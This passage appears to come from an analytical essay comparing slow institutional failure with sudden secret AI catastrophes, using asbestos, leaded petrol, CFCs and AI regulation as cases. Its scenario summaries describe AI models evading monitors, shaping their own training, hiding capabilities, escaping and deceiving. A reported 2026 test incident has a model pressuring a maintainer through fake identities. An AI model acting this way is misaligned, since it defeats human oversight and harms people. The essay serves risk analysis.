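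These histories come from people with a stake in them. Herbert Needleman did some of the research on children that the lead industry attacked, and David Gee was once a trade union safety adviser. *Late Lessons* also selects warnings that came true, while officials have to decide about all of them. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation, and judged only four to be clear false alarms. That suggests governments don't overreact very often, but it doesn't show how many early warnings deserve action, because most mistaken warnings never lead to regulation and so wouldn't be among the cases critics listed.

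### Why the ozone treaty came sooner

Thomas Midgley, the chemist who put lead in petrol, also invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed to cut CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, and they soon strengthened the cut to a ban.

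| | Asbestos in Britain | Leaded petrol in the US | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1898 | 1922 | 1974 |
| Broad agreement on the cause | 1930 for asbestosis, 1964 for mesothelioma | Around 1980 | 1988 |
| First limit | 1931 | 1973 | 1978 in the US, 1987 by treaty |
| Complete ban | 1999 | 1995 | 1996 in richer countries |
| From warning to ban | 101 years | 73 years | 22 years |

Governments set the first limits on both leaded petrol and CFCs before experts broadly agreed on the harm. They signed the ozone treaty while scientists were still working out whether CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Governments could act sooner because they didn't insist on waiting for broad agreement.

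The fourth delay is still long, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Researchers reported signs of healing over Antarctica in 2016, and the United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. The benefit is large despite the delay. Slides from the health network CHE (2013) cite an estimate of 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts avoided.

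Three things made the ozone problem easier than most. A small number of chemical companies made nearly all CFCs, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter. Those companies could develop substitutes and expected to profit from them. Scientists could also measure both the ozone and the gases. In 2018 they noticed that the air contained more of one banned CFC than it should, other researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and within about a year the emissions had fallen again. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, so a government had little to gain by staying out. That rule addresses the problem that defeats the strict countries in Critch's Production Web.

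Control over AI is only partly concentrated. A handful of companies build the most capable models, and they depend on very few chip makers. But slow harms come mostly from how AI is used, and millions of firms, ministries and schools decide that for themselves. Some of them use models they have downloaded and can keep.

The lack of substitutes is a bigger problem. A refrigerator cools just as well with another gas, but a bank that has automated its lending would have to rehire people, which would cost more. The bank does have alternatives if it only needs to change which system it uses, for example to one that leaves better records for auditors.

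No measurement tracks human control over institutions the way ozone readings track the ozone layer. Labour's share of income is about the closest, but it started falling long before current AI. People can also count serious incidents or measure the computing power that goes into a model, but those figures are more useful for assessing sudden dangers than slow ones.

A company can withdraw an AI model within a day if the model runs on the company's own computers. None of the three older hazards could be removed that quickly; asbestos, for example, stays in walls, and CFCs stay in the air. The fourth delay could therefore be very short for AI, if the people who relied on the model can still do without it.

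### How fast AI law is moving

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, in April 2021. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, describes what followed. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, which didn't exist yet, so legislators added one before the law was published in July 2024. In 2026 they amended the law and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets credit (European Commission, *AI Act*). The rules for sensitive uses will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal.

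The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law, so the law relies heavily on standards to turn a principle such as "accuracy" into something an engineer can test. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one that August, and by October 2026 they had finished one standard. In the terms used earlier, this is partly a failure of performance, because the institutions missed their own deadlines.

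It is also not obvious that the extra time will help. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and concludes that Brussels has only bought itself time. Raposo thinks the Act regulates too much, so the criticism is not that Europe has become too lenient with AI companies. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak similarly wouldn't assume that pausing AI gives society useful time to adapt if the danger is "diffuse, politically contested, and gradual until it is not".

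Britain has no dedicated AI law. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants an international agreement first and hopes to reach one during its G20 presidency in 2027, although Parliament is pressing for stronger rules at home. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) mentions plans for cybersecurity reviews and legislation, which need not wait for an agreement. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. On that account, Britain is still in the second delay and is unlikely to have got through the third.

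There is a good argument for Britain seeking international agreement before it legislates, because rules that many countries share don't drive companies abroad. But this makes British law depend on governments that may never agree. The United States opposes global controls on AI, while China would accept oversight within the United Nations, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

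A government can write narrower rules much faster, as China did for generative AI. It published draft rules in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out, and put a softened version into force that August. But China's legislature has yet to pass a comprehensive AI law, which the cabinet put on its legislative agenda in 2023.

AI developers release new models far more often than governments pass laws to regulate them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.5 that November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A developer releasing only two models a year would release 13 between the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act and the start of the first high-risk rules. It would release two or three during the 16 months by which the European Union postponed those rules.

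A good rule doesn't mention any particular model, so the law is less outdated than that comparison suggests. A duty to explain why a bank refused a loan applies just as well to next year's software. Evidence goes out of date much faster. If a careful study of how AI affects children takes two years, and developers release a model every six months, the results will describe a system four releases old. The developer can reply that the current one is better, and may be right, but nobody will know for another two years. This is the same latency lacuna that occurred with dust.

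### What the public can notice

The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

These surveys show general concern, but not a specific demand that a legislature could act on. When Pew asked people who saw high risks to explain why, the most common answer, that AI would weaken people's skills and relationships, came from only about a quarter of them. Others mentioned false information or a loss of control. A parent who wants chatbots kept away from children, an illustrator who wants payment for training data and a clerk who wants to keep a job can all tell a pollster they are concerned, but no single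 bill would satisfy them.

The people who would pay for a rule can usually organise more easily than the people who would benefit from it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more readily than large groups whose members each have a little. CHE similarly argues that the costs of acting on environmental hazards come soon, are easy to calculate and fall on specific companies, while the benefits come late and are spread over everyone.

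Campaigners have overcome this when they could ask for one thing. In Britain in the early 1980s, a group called CLEAR, backed by a millionaire's money, campaigned for lead-free petrol. The government rejected the idea at first, but two years later, in 1983, it faced an election and accepted a royal commission's recommendation of lead-free petrol within half an hour. A single person's story can also work. In 1982 British television showed a documentary about Alice Jefferson, who was dying of mesothelioma at 47 after working for a few months in an asbestos factory. Doll called the film unscientific and emotional, but the government responded by tightening the rules, as its own inquiry had recommended three years before.

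Something similar may have happened in the AI Act. The amendments that postponed the high-risk rules also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect in December 2026, a year before the first of the postponed rules. Victims of a "nudification" app know what happened to them and which product was used, whereas someone whom a faulty system rejected for a job will probably just apply for another.

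## How stories of a sudden secret mistake differ

Governments had decades to act on asbestos and leaded petrol, and they took most of that time. They would have far less time in the best-known stories of AI catastrophe, in which the failure stays hidden inside one organisation.

### Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tells the purest version of this story. A company called Galvanic has just trained an AI model called Sable and tests it overnight on hard mathematical problems, using 200,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Galvanic has trained Sable not to try to escape, and automated monitors check for dangerous reasoning. But Sable reasons mostly in strings of numbers instead of English, and its reasoning changes so much during the night that the monitors can no longer detect when it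 is dangerous. The book says that "the clever trick that should have raised an alarm fails to fire", as quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Sable realizes that it could achieve more if it were free. It knows that Galvanic will train it further on whatever thoughts led to good answers, so while solving the problems it repeats the thoughts it wants future copies to have. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproven when the book came out, but it holds back because a proof would attract attention. The next morning the engineers are pleased, and they unknowingly train the repeated thoughts into the model.

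In the scenario from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as SuperSummary's study guide describes it, a developer called Galvanic sells its AI model, Sable, to large companies. The companies' copies of Sable begin to coordinate. They steal the model's files, set up a copy that nobody monitors, and spend months gathering money and influence and sabotaging rival developers. Sable then causes a pandemic that seems to be one researcher's mistake. People devote every GPU in the world to a smaller version of Sable because it can design treatments. Three years after its escape, Sable learns how to make itself far more intelligent, and humanity dies out.

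Sable hides its plan from Galvanic's engineers first and then from everyone else. Doctors and governments can see the pandemic, but they don't know what caused it. Galvanic could have prevented all this with one decision, to stop at the first warning signs. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, a page on the book's website, they call the company's carelessness one of the weakest points in the story. But they expect real companies to blunder more than Galvanic does. They also doubt that a more careful Galvanic would save anyone for long. They argue in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* that if three responsible companies hold back and a fourth doesn't, the fourth will build the dangerous system. The secret mistake is therefore partly a result of competition, which makes Sable more like Critch's Production Web than it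 first appears.

The story depends heavily on a model becoming much more dangerous in a single night. Yudkowsky and Soares think this could happen even faster in reality. *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* explains that they chose an especially slow version so that readers could follow it. AI in Context's 40-minute video of the story makes Sable more like current models by having it reason in words. This makes the technology more believable but the secrecy less so, because people could read Sable's thoughts. They couldn't fully rely on this, though, because a model that OpenAI penalised for planning to cheat stopped writing its plans down.

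### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) spreads the failure over several models. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each generation of AI to help build the next. Agent-4 does much of the company's research and has its own goals, so it tries to ensure that Agent-5 will serve them. OpenBrain's researchers find signs of this, and somebody leaks their concerns to the press. A committee of company and government officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

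The scenario has two endings. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* summarises one, in which OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. In the other, the committee carries on for fear of losing the race with China. AI systems win the government's trust, cover more and more land with factories, and in mid-2030 wipe out humanity with biological weapons.

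Much less is hidden here than in Sable. The committee has seen the evidence against Agent-4, and the public knows there is a problem. Agent-4 still hides how far its goals differ from its developers' and what it is building into its successor. A single vote could prevent the catastrophe. On the four-step test, the institutions detect the problem but then misjudge it or don't act in time. Canada's fisheries minister made a similar choice in 1989, when he set the cod quota far above the level his scientists had calculated.

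Barak finds AI 2027 much more realistic than Sable because it relies less on a sudden jump in ability and more on a chain of improving systems inside plausible institutions. But in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* he argues that the AI 2027 scenario has become less likely, and that people should see warning signs if they are heading toward it. Current models often cheat at a task or break an obvious rule to finish it, but they don't generally pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. As long as that remains true, people can use one AI to monitor another without worrying that the two will conspire. Barak admits that this could change as models become more capable, and that tests for such scheming will become harder to design.

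*My response to AI 2027* (2025) makes a different objection, that only one side seems to benefit from the scenario's technology, which is far beyond today's. If AI can design new diseases, people with good AI should also be much better at detecting and treating them. This objection is strong if the defenders have AI systems they can trust, but in the ending where everyone dies, the attackers are the defenders' own most capable systems.

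### Systems that seek influence

Christiano wrote his 2019 post partly to replace the standard image of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. The first part of the post concerns bad measurement. The second describes a failure he calls "going out with a bang", which begins with the way developers train AI. Training keeps whatever scores well, and that can include a system that seeks influence, because pleasing its developers is a good way to gain influence.

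Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He is worried because influence is useful for almost any goal, while the goal developers intend is a narrow target. He is somewhat reassured because training changes a system gradually, so it might learn roughly the right goal before it is clever enough to seek influence effectively. But if some influence-seeking systems survive training, they will be hard to remove, because when people give more responsibility to systems that seem well behaved, the best way for these systems to gain influence is to seem well behaved.

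For years, these systems do useful work. Occasionally one fails badly, for example when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. People fix these small failures, but Christiano warns that if they do this well, they may never get a medium-sized warning. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack puts some automated systems into situations they weren't trained for, and their failures disrupt other systems. The influence-seeking systems stop cooperating because they now have more to gain from controlling what comes after the crisis. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order one day and find that it has no effect.

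The systems hide their motives from the people who trained them, but the general danger is known. This catastrophe is sudden only at the end. No single act would have prevented it, because many developers built the systems and many organisations came to depend on them. To prevent it, people would have had to make a large and expensive effort to rely less on machines that might fail together.

Christiano adds that if AI improved fast enough, the same problems would play out inside one laboratory and look more like the standard image. His exchange with Carl Shulman below the post suggests that the stories people tell depend on how well they expect AI to go. Optimists find it most realistic that people would get a lot right and still fall short, while pessimists imagine a complete failure. This probably explains much of the difference between Christiano's stories and Sable. It also means that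 an author's choice of story is weak evidence about how AI would fail.

### The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Ken Alibek, later a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, described the cause in a 1999 memoir, having heard the story secondhand from colleagues. He wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust pipe. A technician left a note saying so, but the supervisor didn't copy it into the logbook, and the next shift started the machines with no filter in place. Somebody noticed a few hours later and shut them down.

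At least 66 people died. Local doctors identified anthrax within about ten days, but the authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue samples and notes. The United States raised its suspicions in 1980, though some American scientists, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, found the meat story plausible for years. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's role in 1992, and two years later a team led by Meselson disproved the meat story, showing that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. The team estimated that the plant might have released less than a gram of spores.

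Sverdlovsk partly supports the stories of a sudden secret mistake, because one line in a logbook would probably have prevented these deaths and the government hid the cause for 13 years. But the government couldn't hide the sick people, and the outbreak ended within about two months because anthrax hardly ever passes from one person to another. Sverdlovsk is therefore no evidence for the part of the AI stories in which the mistake keeps growing because an AI system can copy itself and resist attempts to stop it.

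A supervisor forgot to make an entry in the logbook, but that was only part of the cause. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty that banned biological weapons, so many officials had kept the plant secret for years, and no outside inspector could ask about its filters.

### The two kinds of story compared

| | Sudden secret mistake | Slow institutional failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | One error or one hostile AI inside one organisation | No single trigger; steady pressures such as competition or reliance on a bad proxy |
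| **Visibility** | The cause stays hidden until late, even if the harm is obvious | Most of it happens in the open, but people disagree about what it means |
| **Actors at fault** | One or a few | Many, most of whom follow the rules |
| **Time to respond** | Days to months after outsiders find out | Years or decades, though the final stage may be short |
| **First evidence** | A strange test result, an internal log or a whistleblower | Gradual trends, such as officials overruling AI advice less often |
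| **What institutions must get wrong** | They miss or ignore one serious warning | They misjudge many warnings, or act on them too late, for years |

Sable fits the first column almost perfectly. AI 2027 also mostly fits, but the cause becomes known before the decisive vote. Part II of Christiano's post combines the hidden motives of the first column with the many actors of the second.

In a sudden story, institutions need to fail only once, but the AI must be extraordinarily capable, since it has to deceive its makers and then defeat everyone else. A slow story can start with much less impressive AI, but institutions must keep failing for years while people complain and newspapers report the damage. Sceptics about AI's abilities should therefore find the slow stories more plausible, while people with great faith in democratic institutions may find the sudden ones more plausible.

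### One careless developer is enough

In 2023 the researcher Alex Lawsen ranked AI catastrophes by how embarrassed humanity should be if it failed to prevent them. Starting with the most embarrassing, the order was roughly:

1. Someone deliberately uses an AI model to carry out a devastating attack.
2. A model that imitates people imitates a dangerous one and does something terrible.
3. People hand control to systems they can judge only by short-term results.
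4. A model behaves well in every test because it is waiting for an opportunity.
5. A model improves itself so quickly that good safety work becomes useless overnight.

Lawsen ranks five kinds of failure by how much blame people would deserve for them. The first two are embarrassing because developers can already see them coming. Lawsen puts the third, which includes Christiano's and Critch's slow stories, on the level of climate change. The last two are the sudden, hidden failures, which Lawsen finds the most forgivable. If a model passes every test people can devise, trusting it is fairly reasonable, so a sudden catastrophe can begin without anyone behaving stupidly. Lawsen calls the ranking subjective, and it is a poor guide to how likely each failure is.

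Lawsen's main point is that people can fail to prevent even an easily avoidable disaster. If one person's mistake is enough to cause the disaster, the mistake has to be obvious to everyone in a position to make it, not just nearly everyone.

Suppose that 20 developers could each cause a catastrophe by making a certain mistake, and that each has a 1% chance of making it in any year. The chance that all 20 avoid it in a given year is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the chance that at least one makes it is about 18% in one year and about 63% over five years.

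Improving the average developer may not help much. Suppose 19 of the developers cut their risk to 0.1% a year, while the last one becomes reckless and has a risk of 10%. The average risk falls from 1% to about 0.6%, so the industry looks safer. But the chance of a catastrophe is still about 12% a year, compared with under 2% without the reckless developer.

These figures assume that the developers make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same safety method, they would tend to fail together. In the extreme case where either all of them make the mistake or none do, the chance of a catastrophe is only 1% a year.

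Independence has the opposite effect on a slow failure. One careless company can't make a whole society dependent on AI, so suppose a catastrophe requires at least ten of the 20 to make the mistake in the same year. If each has an independent 1% chance of making it, the probability of catastrophe is less than one in a hundred trillion. Slow failures are plausible only if something pushes many actors towards the same mistake, which is why Critch's stories depend heavily on competition.

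### Faults that people fix and faults that stay hidden

Many scenarios combine the two kinds of failure. Christiano's 2021 story takes years to build up, then ends when machines abruptly seize control. In an accumulative catastrophe, a sudden shock may finish off a society that many smaller harms have weakened.

Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on the blog Cold Takes, begins with customer-service systems that give false information or insult people. Companies train them to behave better, complaints become rarer, and some observers conclude that the market has solved the safety problem. Later, more capable systems do worse things, such as falsifying data to make their research look successful or stealing money when asked to earn it. The companies train the systems against the faults they find, and the number of incidents falls again.

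In Karnofsky's story, this training mostly teaches the systems not to get caught. He compares them to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while other riders were failing drug tests, until investigators found he had been running a sophisticated doping operation.

An invented example shows why the companies can't tell the difference. Suppose AI systems misbehave 1,000 times a month and monitors catch 10% of the cases, so the company records 100 incidents. After more training, it records only five. The systems may now misbehave 50 times a month, with the monitors still catching 10%, or they may misbehave as often as before, with the monitors catching only 0.5%. To find out which is true, the company would need another way to estimate how many cases its monitors miss.

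Warning signs return near the end. AI systems at a bank disable its security so that other AI systems can rob it. A party that campaigns for AI rights takes over a small country, apparently by manipulating or bribing people. Many people call for a halt, but by the time anyone has worked out what caused an incident, developers have replaced the system responsible with a more capable one, and the economy depends even more on AI.

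The companies in this story respond to every fault they find, so they pass much of the four-step test. But Karnofsky deliberately assumes that people have made few preparations, and some of the companies' choices are plainly reckless. In one of his imagined debates, an employee asks for more safety research or tighter security, and a colleague refuses because competitors would catch up. The story also depends on AI systems hiding a great deal from people who have good reason to look for it, such as a bank trying to trace lost money.

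### A vulnerable society waiting for a trigger

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) offers a general model of how the two kinds of failure fit together. Over time, companies and governments give AI systems more access, more authority and more important work, because this is profitable and their rivals are doing the same. Eventually society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system could cause a loss of control if something went wrong. Stix and colleagues compare this state to sitting on a powder keg, though nothing has to go wrong at that point.

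The trigger is a malfunction, either misalignment or an ordinary fault. A system with an ordinary fault stops working properly, as when GPT-3 responded to a question about a rare string of characters by explaining the word "distribute". Even if researchers solved misalignment, ordinary faults would remain, and nobody could prove that a serious one would never occur.

Under this model, investigators could describe the same catastrophe as either slow or sudden. They would find a malfunction in one system if they asked what went wrong on the last day, and years of decisions by many organisations if they asked why the malfunction mattered so much. Both descriptions would be right, just as the missing filter and the secrecy around the plant both helped cause the deaths in Sverdlovsk.

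Stix and colleagues go further and argue that a vulnerable society will almost certainly lose control eventually, because "every deployment is a roll of the dice". That conclusion is too strong. If the chance of a disaster stays at 1% a year, a disaster becomes almost certain in the long run, though it takes about 69 years to become more likely than not. But if people learn from smaller faults and halve the risk every year, the chance of a disaster ever happening is only about 2%. The argument depends on whether safety improves faster than people hand over more control. They give reasons to doubt that it will, since every new use of AI changes the risk, but they don't estimate either rate.

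In these stories, a vulnerable society may also not know why no catastrophe has happened yet. Its safeguards might be working, or an AI system might still be gathering resources, and the two would look the same from the outside.

### What the July 2026 incident shows about visibility

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and its cyber safeguards switched off. The model attacked a real software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. According to the institute, nobody was harmed. In October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, and Anthropic published its own assessment, in which it called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

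The incident gives some support to people who expect dangerous behaviour to come to light. The public learned about it within about three months, compared with 13 years for the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, even though both organisations had reasons to be embarrassed. The institute also reproduced the behaviour by running the scenario again, and faults are much easier to study once researchers can reproduce them. The model didn't attack less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, although when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

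Other details fit the stories of a secret mistake. A single test of one model, with one risky combination of settings, was enough to involve a stranger, even though the organisation that ran it exists to make AI safer. A less careful organisation could make the same mistake and might have less reason to publish it.

The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but their output more often described the scenario as a test. The models may have become safer, or they may behave better when they pick up signs that someone is watching. Karnofsky's story contains the same ambiguity. Published incidents also don't show how many others went unnoticed. Estimating that would require searching a random sample of ordinary AI use for similar behaviour, including cases where nobody had complained.

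## Would society correct itself in time?

The best general objection to the slow scenarios is probably that a society that fails slowly has years to notice the trouble and change course. Voters can replace a government, judges can forbid a practice and workers can strike, and if one attempt fails, the next may succeed. Carl Shulman raises a version of this objection when he doubts that a half-controlled world could last. The objection's strength depends on a society's correction capacity, meaning its ability to notice harm, agree on the cause and reverse the harm.

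### Ten chances to change course

Suppose the imaginary country gets ten opportunities over twenty years to take back control from its AI systems: five elections, two court cases, a general strike, a budget crisis and a scandal over faulty audits. Each has a 30% chance of success. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%.

If there is also a 20% chance that one shared cause blocks every attempt, the probability of total failure is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.028, or about 22%. For example, ministries might be unable to function for a week without their AI systems, so whoever wins an election, court case or strike can't act on the victory.

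Extra attempts barely help when a shared cause can make them all fail. With a hundred attempts instead of ten, the probability that they all fail is still 20%. Raising each attempt's chance of success from 30% to 50% also leaves that probability just above 20%, but halving the probability of the shared cause lowers it to about 13%.

Each failed attempt is also evidence that a shared cause is blocking all of them. After five failures, the probability of a shared cause has risen from 20% to about 60%, and the chance of five more failures is about 67%. Someone who still believed the attempts were independent would put that chance at 17%.

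In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne apply the same reasoning to AI risk as a whole. They describe four layers of protection: extremely powerful AI proves too hard to build, humanity bans it, its goals give it no reason to destroy people, or people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. One working layer is enough, but the overall risk depends on whether the layers tend to fail together, as AI checkers do when they share a blind spot. They also count it as survival if AI systems govern the world but leave people considerable freedom in their private lives. Under the stricter definition of catastrophe used here, a permanent loss of political control would count as one even if everyone lived.

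A slow catastrophe is plausible only if society's failures to correct itself are linked. Dependence on AI could link them, as could workers' loss of leverage, disputes about what is causing the harm, and pressure from rival countries.

### Would people stay passive?

Jedlička thinks that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group treat people too much like onlookers. In their scenarios, technology changes society, mostly for the worse. He argues that people also interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He admits these revolts often had little lasting effect, but many of the workers AI displaces will be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

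Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and wealth depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it. He also expects countries to respond differently, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI. People might even react strongly enough to the expectation of very powerful AI to redirect its development before anyone builds it, so a prediction of disaster could help prevent the disaster. He calls this reaction a "social singularity".

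The criticism is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss conflict, though mainly to explain why people would lose. They ask directly whether people would notice the danger and coordinate to stop it, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. They add that strikes lose force when an employer can use AI instead, and that a government with AI surveillance might predict and prevent a revolution.

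Jedlička is right that they never follow a case in which people resist early, while employers and armies still need them, and win. His complaint fits Kasirzadeh's scenario better. That scenario includes riots, rival blocs and citizens who resist surveillance, but the resistance only leads to more surveillance.

An invented example shows how much early resistance matters. Suppose the first attempt to change course has a 30% chance of success, but people lose leverage over time, so each later attempt is a fifth less likely to work than the one before. The second then has a 24% chance and the tenth only 4%. Even if the attempts fail independently, all ten fail about 23% of the time. With unlimited attempts, they would still all fail about 19% of the time. There is a 57% chance that at least one of the first three attempts succeeds, which is more than all the later ones could add.

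Differences between countries should make their failures less closely linked. If three countries each had an independent 22% chance of total failure, all three would fail only about 1% of the time. A country that had kept its human officials could then help the others rebuild. Kulveit and colleagues describe the harm as "global and permanent" without considering this possibility in any detail. But they do argue that governments will fear falling behind rivals that hand more power to AI, which is a reason to doubt that failures would be independent.

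Jedlička thinks a government that crushes a revolt could delay change for decades, and he warns against assuming that humanity will cope with AI just because it has coped with other technologies.

### Resistance in 2025 and 2026

People have already begun to resist AI, with mixed results. American video game performers went on strike in July 2024, largely over AI, and approved a new contract a year later. It requires companies to get a performer's consent before they create a digital replica, and lets performers suspend that consent during a strike so that companies can't use the replicas to break it. Game companies can still use AI under the contract.

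Dockworkers have even more leverage. They closed American ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024, and the contract they ratified the following February limits automation until 2030. Employers who could run the ports without them would have had much less reason to agree to those limits.

Other protesters have had less effect. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes and an attempt to sabotage AI models by poisoning their training data, and judges current protests "not large enough to halt AI diffusion".

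Local opposition to data centres has been more successful. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks it, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents helped to block or delay between late March and June 2025. By value, most were delayed. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre. Residents' opposition led the developer to switch to a cooling system that uses less water, but the developer carried on with plans for a site outside the city.

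Votes can also come too late to affect a decision. In November 2025, two Democrats won seats on the commission that regulates Georgia's electricity companies, after a campaign about rising bills and, in part, data centres. In December, before the winners took office, the existing commissioners approved a huge expansion of the power supply, mostly for data centres.

Legislators have sometimes acted. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump tried to restrict those laws by executive order that December. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an essay hostile to the industry, he had accepted some regulation by March 2026 because of public discontent before the midterm elections. That autumn, he still rejected calls for regulation to slow AI down.

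Narrow laws have had clearer effects. After Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, some companies blocked their apps there, though others changed nothing while they waited for legal advice. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot Grok because users were making sexual images of real people without their consent. Its owner restricted the feature within days.

These cases count against the idea that people will do nothing. The disputes changed deployment most when the harm was obvious and one company could fix it. But overall, companies kept adding data centres and finding new uses for AI. Most opponents were worried about jobs, bills, water or abuse, so these disputes don't show whether people would organise against a gradual loss of control.

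### Do people sleepwalk into disasters?

Forecasters may underestimate how hard people will work to prevent a disaster. Stefan Schubert calls this "sleepwalk bias" in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). One of his examples is the year 2000 problem. Experts feared that computers would fail because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, but programmers fixed most of the important systems in time.

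Schubert suggests two reasons for the bias. It is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will respond to it. People also confuse predictions with warnings. Someone who wants action has a reason to say that disaster is coming, because a warning that it will come if nobody acts is less alarming when everyone knows that somebody will do something. The prediction may then turn out false because it prompted enough work to prevent the disaster.

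This is a good reason to be suspicious of the slow scenarios. Many of the people who write them are trying to prevent what they describe, and a story in which officials solve the problem after a few years makes a poor warning. But commenters on Schubert's essay pointed out that people had blundered into the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis. One suggested checking how often a representative sample of past warnings came true, which would be a better test than trading examples, but much harder. Schubert replied that he meant the bias only as one reason to be less pessimistic, and that other reasons might outweigh it.

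He later listed five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

1. The disaster arrives too fast for people to react.
2. It is unclear whether it will happen, or hard to observe.
3. People can see it, but more immediate concerns seem more important.
4. Conflict or free-riding prevents cooperation.
5. The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

By Schubert's criteria, people are unusually likely to sleepwalk into slow AI failure. It doesn't meet the first condition until near the end, but it could easily meet the next three, because labour's share of income is a poor measure of human control, a bank's customers care more about getting a loan today than about who runs the bank in twenty years, and firms that slow down alone lose business. In Christiano's 2021 story, it also meets the fifth, because alignment turns out to be harder than people hoped.

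The year 2000 problem had almost none of the features that make a problem hard to correct in time. Everyone knew the date, experts agreed on the cause, and a company could repair its own computers without waiting for its competitors. If people disagree about the cause of a harm, they may work just as hard but fix the wrong thing.

### If AI spreads slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They treat inventing new methods, developing products and adopting those products as separate steps. A laboratory can make a sudden advance, but a hospital still has to buy the product, retrain its staff and change its routines. They call this gradual change the median outcome, but don't estimate how likely it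 is.

They expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. In an earlier study, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old, partly because people find it hard to anticipate how a complex model will fail. A tool that the company Epic sold for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors often do because they suspect sepsis.

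Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulators to respond when AI causes harm. After the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, in which American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, regulators introduced rules to pause trading when a price moves too far. Narayanan and Kapoor would prepare for AI disasters mainly by making society more resilient. They think drastic measures against superintelligence could make things much worse if AI turns out to be ordinary technology.

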